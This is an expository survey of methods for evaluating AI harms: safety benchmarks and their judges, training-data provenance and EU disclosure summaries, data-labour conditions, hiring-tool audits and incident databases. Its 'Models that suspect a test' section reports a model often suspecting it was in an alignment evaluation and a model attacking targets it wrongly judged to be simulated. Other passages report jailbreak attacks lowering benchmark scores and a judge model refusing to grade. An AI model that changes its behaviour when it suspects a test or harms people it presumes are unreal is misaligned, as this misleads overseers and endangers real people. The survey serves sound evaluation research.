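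The same reply can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another. Detailed medical advice with a disclaimer passes AILuminate but would probably score 0 on AIR-Bench. Another AIR-Bench prompt asks the model, acting as a bank's assistant, to decide whether a customer gets a $50,000 loan. Refusing may be right where the law requires a human to make the decision, but elsewhere it may just be unhelpful.

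HELM Safety and AIR-Bench both run on Stanford's HELM software. By version 1.17.0, HELM Safety covered 81 models, according to the entry for *SimpleSafetyTests* in Stanford's AIMS database. But HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations to its leaderboards, so newer models will be missing from them. This is a problem for company gradings that draw on such benchmarks, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

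### From a failure rate to people exposed

A violation rate gives every prompt equal weight, however common or dangerous the request is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

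The team suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that request. In AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm prompts and 95.1 per cent of hate prompts, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. In a large collection of real chats, self-harm requests made up 5 in 10,000 and hate requests 14 in 10,000. The model would therefore fail to refuse about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hate requests per million chats, a sixfold difference. This estimate doesn't account for severity, and one bad reply about self-harm could do more damage than many insults.

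Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated conversations with distressed teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5 per cent of the time. The team nonetheless estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because it assumed a platform share of 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough estimates of exposure rather than counts of observed injuries.

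### ImpactBench: whole conversations

AILuminate assesses a single reply, as do 68 per cent of the benchmarks in that review, but some harms appear only later in a conversation. For example, a model may at first ask for a student's own ideas, then write the whole essay several messages later.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026 by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, simulates such conversations. Its 809 metrics, assembled from 26 benchmarks, each describe one observable behaviour. The 460 positive metrics describe desirable behaviour, such as recommending professional help, and the 349 negative ones undesirable behaviour, such as making value judgements for the user.

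MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests models through simulated conversations. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version, which gives six scenarios. A second model plays a user who has a hidden adversarial goal and raises certain points at set moments. Running the scenarios for all 809 metrics on ten models produces 48,540 conversations. A judge model then classifies each conversation by whether the behaviour being measured occurred.

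The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. Results varied widely by area:

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

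The low scores for learning came partly from models doing students' analysis for them. In health conversations, models often gave useful information but also diagnosed conditions and recommended medication without involving a clinician. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking to them only 1.7 per cent of the time. Models did worse with teenagers than with adults on some measures, such as offering small steps to try on their own, which they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to do for teenagers.

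MIT Media Lab concludes that models promote good outcomes more reliably than they avoid bad ones. The two headline percentages only weakly support this because they measure different behaviours in different scenarios. More pressure from the simulated user would lower the 53.1 per cent figure even if the models stayed the same. Comparisons between models on the same metrics are more reliable. The ten models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding undesirable behaviour but only 15.9 in showing desirable behaviour, although some models next to each other in the ranking swapped places when the team changed the weighting.

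To check the judge, outside experts gave 297 ratings covering 18 metrics. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of cases. With only two possible verdicts, some agreement would happen by luck, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the published value of 0.667 puts the judge two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This value implies a chance agreement of about 50 per cent, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 is roughly 0.667. The experts often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric, so for some behaviours there was hardly any consensus for the judge to match.

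ImpactBench uses simulated users, so it measures a model's behaviour rather than the harm that results. For example, a model fails a metric if it writes a student's essay, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much less a real student would have learned. The pass rates also don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The project also publishes an AI Nutrition Label for each model. The sample labels on MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* give letter grades for avoiding seven kinds of harm, such as unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and for promoting seven benefits, such as learning and creativity. A parent can read a label in a minute, but the grades describe the model under test conditions. A tutoring app built on that model may behave differently because it may have its own instructions, memory and safeguards.

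### Who judges the judge

Few evaluators could afford to pay people to read 48,540 conversations, so automated judges are hard to avoid, but they can fail in ways that make the worst systems look safer. Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused to grade harmful text and successfully graded only 72.8 per cent of one weak model's replies to HarmBench. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are harmful and a judge refuses to grade 25 of those 40. If the evaluator drops the ungraded replies, the measured violation rate falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent (15 of 75).

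Judges may also favour models from their own developer. AILuminate uses a panel of judges partly for this reason, and MLCommons keeps the panel's members secret so that nobody can build the same judges into a product as a filter and get a perfect score. The secrecy also makes the judges' errors harder for outsiders to examine. AIR-Bench uses a publicly named judge, GPT-4o, which also helped to write the prompts. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between its scores and those of human annotators. That is higher than ImpactBench's 0.667, probably in part because a refusal is easier to recognise than, say, encouragement of emotional dependence.

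### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Stanford AIMS marks SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, along with the HELM Safety versions of *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*. A perfect score on a small test is also limited evidence of safety. A model that passes all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests could still fail up to about 3 per cent of similar requests, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

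Saturation is partly due to evaluators making harmful requests directly, without trying to bypass the model's safeguards. HELM Safety does this with HarmBench's requests, whereas the original test applied 16 methods of attack to them. When Kaiyom and colleagues used prompts from one automated attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.981 to 0.879, which increased its distance from a perfect score sixfold. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of refinement.

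Newer models have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in standard use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. The standard grade therefore describes how a system behaves with unskilled users, while skilled and persistent users may matter more for serious misuse. Scale Labs' FORTRESS benchmark tests for misuse by such users with expert-written attacks, and pairs each attack with a harmless request to identify models that refuse too much.

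### Languages and accidental safety

MLCommons publishes results from the AILuminate safety test for English and French, and lists a Chinese version. The English standard follows US cultural norms, which narrows its scope. For a pilot in Hindi, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. It did so because machine translation and a lay knowledge of Hindi-speaking culture had limited the earlier prompts.

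A low violation rate in a poorly supported language may be misleading. In another pilot, which combined images with text in 11 languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. Such a model could become more dangerous as its language skills improve. An evaluator can check for misunderstanding by also asking harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the model can't answer those either, its safe replies are little evidence about its safeguards.

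### Models that suspect a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but if it becomes more careful, the measured violation rate will be too low. Using more prompts will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Evaluators can disguise the test, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their rankings of applicants, or compare the results with behaviour in real use.

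Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated repeats of the security test, Anthropic's model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such an attack as important evidence of a fault, even if the developer thinks the model knew nobody would be hurt, because a model that relies on invalid reasons to decide its targets are simulated could make the same mistake with real people.

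## Inspecting training data and the work behind it

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how its developer obtained the text and pictures it learned from, or about who labelled them. Evaluators have to inspect the data itself or, if they can't get it, whatever the developer has written about it. They have five questions to answer, and each needs an indicator:

| Question | Possible indicator |
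|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Share of the content that inspectors can trace to a named source |
| Did its owners permit this use? | Share of the content whose licence, source terms and opt-out signals all allow training |
| Did the people behind it get paid? | Labellers' earnings per hour, and payments to authors |
| What does it contain? | Share of a random sample that is illegal or reveals personal information |
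| Whom does it leave out? | Share of the content by language or region, compared with population |

Sampling works badly for finding rare but serious content. Suppose an evaluator checks 3,000 random images from a dataset of a billion and finds nothing illegal. At the 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or a million images, could still be illegal. The evaluator would have to scan every file with software that recognises known illegal images, though it can miss new ones.

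### Licences and the terms behind them

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, has carried out the largest inspections of whether the sources of training data permit its use. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced 1,858 text datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024. Specialists traced each dataset through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources, then compared its licence with the terms of those sources.

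A dataset's licence often conflicts with the terms of the source its contents came from. For example, a set of questions and answers may carry a licence that allows commercial use even though a commercial chatbot wrote the answers and the chatbot's terms forbid using them to build a competitor.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets inspected | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content whose own licence rules out commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
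| Content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

A developer who read only the dataset licences would have found a bar on commercial use for about a fifth of the text and missed the restrictions on nearly all the rest. The bottom row may overstate the problem because it counts content as restricted if even one of its sources is. Developers use these text datasets to refine a model after its main training, so the figures don't describe the much larger collections of web pages used earlier.

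Longpre and colleagues also found that organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2 per cent of the content, while those in North America and Europe had created 93 per cent of the text and over 60 per cent of the hours of speech and video. The number of languages grew every year, but content was divided among them about as unequally in 2024 as in 2013.

### Withdrawing permission to crawl

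Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, documented a sudden rise in such requests. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the training collections studied in April 2023 and more than 5 per cent a year later. For the most actively maintained sites, they covered more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, a widely used collection, and a site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt.

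More recent figures depend heavily on which sites researchers count. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4 per cent of the 100,000 most popular sites and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. For *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda looked far beyond popular sites, crawling 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. Of these, 45,837, or 1.3 per cent, had an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent for German sites to 3.82 per cent for Czech ones.

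Lawenda then compared the files with templates from web hosts and shop platforms to find out who had written them. One template, from the e-commerce platform Shoptet, produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. Shoptet refuses AI training on behalf of its shops unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. Without that template, the Czech rate would be 0.84 per cent. Default opt-outs like this apply to 60 to 95 per cent of a platform's sites, but when owners have to turn the opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1 per cent do.

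The opt-out rate is therefore a poor measure of what website owners want, because some who object to AI training may not know that they can opt out through robots.txt.

Lawenda's national rates are probably also too low. The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a web archive that is the main source of web data for AI training. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear on those lists. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30 per cent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent of those on the Common Crawl list.

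Website owners may also opt out too late to prevent copying. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of captioned images built from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. It suggests that owners withdrew permission after Common Crawl had archived their pages. An evaluator who checks robots.txt today may therefore misjudge what the owner allowed when the page was copied.

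### The EU's training-content summary

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All data | Size, in one of three broad ranges, plus the kinds of content and languages |
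| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type |
| Licensed data | Whether licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products |
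| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else, including data labelled by people | A description in words |

Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Small companies may list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission limited what developers must disclose. They don't have to reveal the proportions of their sources or list individual works, so a novelist could read a compliant summary without learning whether the training data includes a particular book. Owners of sites outside the top 10 per cent can ask the developer directly, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

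Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the domain list should rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, and how to measure their size. An hour of video can take up more storage than a year of a newspaper's text, so a single ranking by file size could leave out most publishers.

### How developers have filled it in

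OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rule took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. An evaluator scores up to 242 items as 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights each by importance. The weighted averages give one percentage for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). In January 2026 the team found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, an open Swiss model, did best, with 93 per cent for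 transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent.

These grades apply to the document, not the data. Bria 3.2, an image model, got a B+ and an A. Its developer reports using only licensed data. The template has very few questions about licensed data, and the grading scheme excludes questions that don't apply.

More summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, gained its powers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries an average grade of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one but seemed to need it.

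OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) earned a C+ and a D+. It names Common Crawl but not which of its many dated versions OpenAI used, so nobody can look up the pages. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as legal and government resources. The template has boxes for "yes" and "no" on licensing, but OpenAI added and ticked a third, "Other (see below)". The summary does name three models that generated training data, and it identifies the crawler GPTBot, whose name site owners need in order to block it.

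According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that EU regulators also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Fines for a missing or inadequate training-data summary can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

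### Pay, exposure and the right to organise

The template has almost no questions about the people who label data. Under "other sources", OpenAI mentions "experienced professionals" who created examples of office work, but not their pay, number or location. A developer could get top marks for its summary while its labellers earned less than the minimum wage, so evaluations should include separate criteria for labour.

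To assess pay, the evaluator should divide a worker's earnings by all the hours worked, including unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks, and compare the result with a living wage in the worker's country. A labeller who earns $12 for six hours of tasks and three hours of waiting makes $1.33 an hour. Counting only the hours spent on tasks would give $2.

Both the amount and the kind of exposure to disturbing material matter. A questionnaire in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) asks data workers how often they see graphic content, with answers such as "never", "every other day" and "several times each day". These answers separate frequent from occasional exposure, but they don't show whether the exposure lasted two minutes or two hours.

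The right to organise means workers can join a union and bargain without losing their contracts. An evaluator should check whether this protection extends to subcontractors' staff, since many labellers and moderators work for outsourcing firms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that conditions at such firms can improve when outsiders intervene, particularly clients who can demand changes. A union that can negotiate only with the subcontractor may therefore achieve little.

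*I've Seen Enough* (2025) includes a survey of 45 US workers, of whom 19 were content moderators and 26 were technology support workers or data labellers. The moderators worked about 38 hours a week and spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Seventeen of the 19 had moderated material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children, and 15 had moderated terrorist content. Eleven earned at least $90,000 a year. The support workers and labellers had similar hours and incomes, but differed significantly from the moderators in the amount and kind of distressing material they handled.

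Well-paid workers can thus still have heavy exposure, which an evaluator who measured only wages would miss. But the sample was only 19 people. Even if they were a random sample of US moderators, the true average could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 5.9 hours a day. We also can't infer much from them about outsourced workers in poorer countries. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* describes the psychological effects of moderation as largely uncompensated and unrecognised.

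Surveys depend on memory and on who agrees to answer. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) instead uses the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. For an employee, that could include records of hours and tasks.

### When the dataset is closed

Longpre and colleagues could trace their datasets because anyone can download them. The developers of most leading models don't release their training data, so outsiders can't check which pages a developer kept after filtering, whether it respected opt-outs as it claims, or what it bought from data brokers. Outsiders can try to extract memorised passages from the model, but failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on it.

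The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand changes. It will not check whether particular works were in the training data, so authors have to pursue that question themselves, if necessary in court.

Full access wouldn't answer every question about permission either. Lawenda points out that the owner of a website often doesn't hold the rights to its content. Whoever wrote a robots.txt file that allows training may therefore have had no authority to allow it.

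### Is training without consent a harm?

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out in machine-readable form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what counts as machine-readable beyond robots.txt. The Commission opened a consultation on copyright and AI in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Personal data raises a separate legal question, and EU data protection authorities published draft guidelines on it in July, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). Whether a use of data is legal does not determine whether it harms anyone.

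People who consider it a harm to train on work without the owner's agreement point first to lost income. A translator may lose commissions to a model that learned partly from her own translations. They also object to the loss of control. According to OpenAI's summary, its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, a decade before the company announced GPTBot, so owners could not block the crawler by name during those years. An owner who leaves a crawler unblocked has not thereby agreed to training. *terms.txt*, which argues that sites should be paid, notes that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve more than one purpose, so an owner who refuses training may also disappear from search results.

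Defenders reply that the author still has the text and that any one person's contribution is tiny. A novel of 130,000 tokens is about one part in 77 million of a ten-trillion-token dataset. If a developer divided $1 billion in proportion to length, the novelist would get $13. Refusals also have drawbacks for everyone else, because a developer that respects all of them may end up with worse sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared how news sites treat AI crawlers. According to Lawenda, it found that 60.0 per cent of reputable sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

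The $13 figure doesn't address the translator's loss, which depends on what the model can do, not on her share of the data. But her argument is also incomplete, because she might lose just as many commissions to a model trained only on the work of willing translators, in which case asking her permission would not have protected her income.

The case for harm is therefore strongest where a model's output depends on a particular person's work, for example when it imitates a named illustrator or reproduces a song. In November 2025 a Munich court held that lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. For most other public text, the case rests on whether losing control over one's words is itself an injury, which people reasonably disagree about. The claim about income is easier to test. Researchers could compare the earnings of illustrators whose work was in a training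 set with those of similar illustrators whose work was not, but they would first need to know whose work was in the set.

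## Audits and incident records of systems in use

Evaluators have to study systems already in use to learn what happened to the people those systems judged, because tests of models and datasets cannot show this. They can audit a system, which means checking its decisions against stated criteria, or collect published reports of harm.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

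The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer who weights a score at 40 per cent and two interviews at 30 per cent each therefore needs an audit, but one who weights the score and a single interview at 50 per cent each probably doesn't.

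The auditor must calculate the ratio of selection rates described earlier, which the city calls the impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 4 are from group A and 16 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

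When a group is small, one selection can decide whether its ratio falls below four-fifths, the usual warning line in US hiring. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 white men. The women's selection rate is 0.789 times the men's, the only ratio in the example below four-fifths. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also have left these women out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

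Local Law 144 requires audits to calculate this ratio, but it sets no minimum and attaches no consequences to a low result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers don't have to take any specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

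### What anyone knows about compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023 for the required audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't check, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply.

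Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that line. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold results, since *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that relies on a published ratio could cost far more.

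The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75 per cent of them.

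DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had more money and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was one of its new commissioner's early priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### An audit of four million applications

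*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed audit, which no law required. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees and uses it to determine whether to recommend each applicant. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

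US guidelines apply the four-fifths test to one job at a time. When the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, or about 82 of 772. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced. The recommendations pass the test when all positions are combined, because the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

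Combining data from different jobs can hide a disparity because opposite differences cancel out. If one job takes 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 80 of 100 from group B, and another does the reverse, the combined ratio is 1.0. Local Law 144 allows such pooling. According to DCWP, an audit can combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different types of positions. Pooling could therefore partly explain the high ratios in published reports, as could employers' choices about what to publish.

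The 82 positions are probably an undercount. Only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 who did. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Without that correction, the count rises to 136. The audit didn't examine whether the games predict success at work, so some of the disparities might be defensible in court.

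The records also let the researchers follow individual applicants across several employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. They compared this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, rejection by every employer was about as common as expected by chance.

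Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reliance on one vendor makes the same people fail repeatedly. The mechanism is plausible, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and some employers share a model. The comparison with the economists' fictitious applicants is less persuasive, because the economists designed them to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would fail more often even with unrelated vendors.

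### What an auditor needs to see

The pymetrics audit depended on unusually good access. The researchers had data on individual decisions, and the company ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models to show how those applicants would have done elsewhere. The agreement protected confidential information about companies but gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist by hand. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for mid-salary jobs, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women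 and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.786.

The audit could not determine why. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords staff used, and the vendor did not disclose how its software matches and ranks people. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Either the service had excluded them or somebody had removed their records.

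| What an auditor needs | What it is for | pymetrics | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on individual applicants, including rejections | Comparing selection rates job by job | Yes | Partly: no record of the profiles each search left out |
| Applicants' sex, race or other group | Comparing groups at all | Race for 40% of applicants | Gender for 76% of records |
| A way to run the model on chosen cases | Separating the model's effect from other causes | Yes, through the company | No |
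| Records of what staff did with the output | Finding human causes of a disparity | No | No |
| Later performance at work | Checking whether the tool rejected suitable people | No | No |

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Casper and colleagues, whom Galdón-Clavell cites, argue that a rigorous audit also requires access to the model's internals and information about how people developed and deployed it. The Barcelona case supports the second requirement in particular, since the model's code alone would not reveal which filters a staff member had chosen.

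Audits also need to be repeated. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink when the underlying rates fall, so fairer treatment may explain little of the narrowing.

### How an event becomes an incident

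An audit covers one system in detail, while incident databases cover many systems but contain only what somebody noticed and published. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news stories, academic papers and other public reports of problems with AI systems, and groups reports about the same event into one incident. Anyone can propose a report, and the organisation also searches for reports itself.

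Researchers can apply their own coding rules to the database to classify the kind of harm each incident involved. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out one such scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework requires four elements: an entity that experienced harm or could have, a harmful event or a credible possibility of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without it.

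This last test excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after maintenance, so CSET doesn't count the crash as an AI harm. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software was slow to recognise somebody crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

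CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. For tangible harm, annotators also record whether it happened, nearly happened or could happen later. When a self-driving car runs a red light, they record a harm event if it hits a pedestrian, a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty, because the same fault could injure somebody later. They don't make these distinctions for intangible harm, since public reports rarely contain enough detail and reasonable people disagree. For example, the annotators considered a Scottish football match at which an AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and whether that harmed anybody is a matter of opinion.

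The 2023 framework has no severity scale, though Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread. Coders can record quantities such as the number of people injured, but these don't put a death and a lost job on the same scale.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own monitor, which gathers cases from news reports. Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, an "incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it could plausibly do so. The OECD also defines a "serious incident" and a "disaster", which gives a rough scale of severity. The harm can be indirect, so the OECD's approach may admit cases that fail CSET's test of a direct link.

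### Coding the pymetrics case

The pymetrics findings appeared in 2026, although the decisions are older. CSET's rules for the AI Incident Database would apply to them as follows:

1. AI system: CSET includes machine learning and excludes fixed formulas. The pymetrics models learned from employees' games, so they qualify.
2. Entity: for intangible harm, a group with a shared characteristic is enough, and Black applicants to the 82 positions are such a group. For tangible harm, CSET requires a specific victim whom somebody could potentially identify. Each applicant has a unique ID in the records, so this is possible too.
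3. Harm: unequal recommendation rates fit CSET's category of differential treatment, which is intangible. Lost wages would be tangible. But the records stop at the recommendation, so nobody can confirm that a particular applicant would have got the job. A coder could not call this a harm event, and it isn't a near-miss either, because luck did not prevent the harm. It would have to go down as an issue.
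4. Direct link: the models produced the unequal recommendations, so the link to differential treatment is clear. The link to lost wages is weaker because employers made the final decisions.
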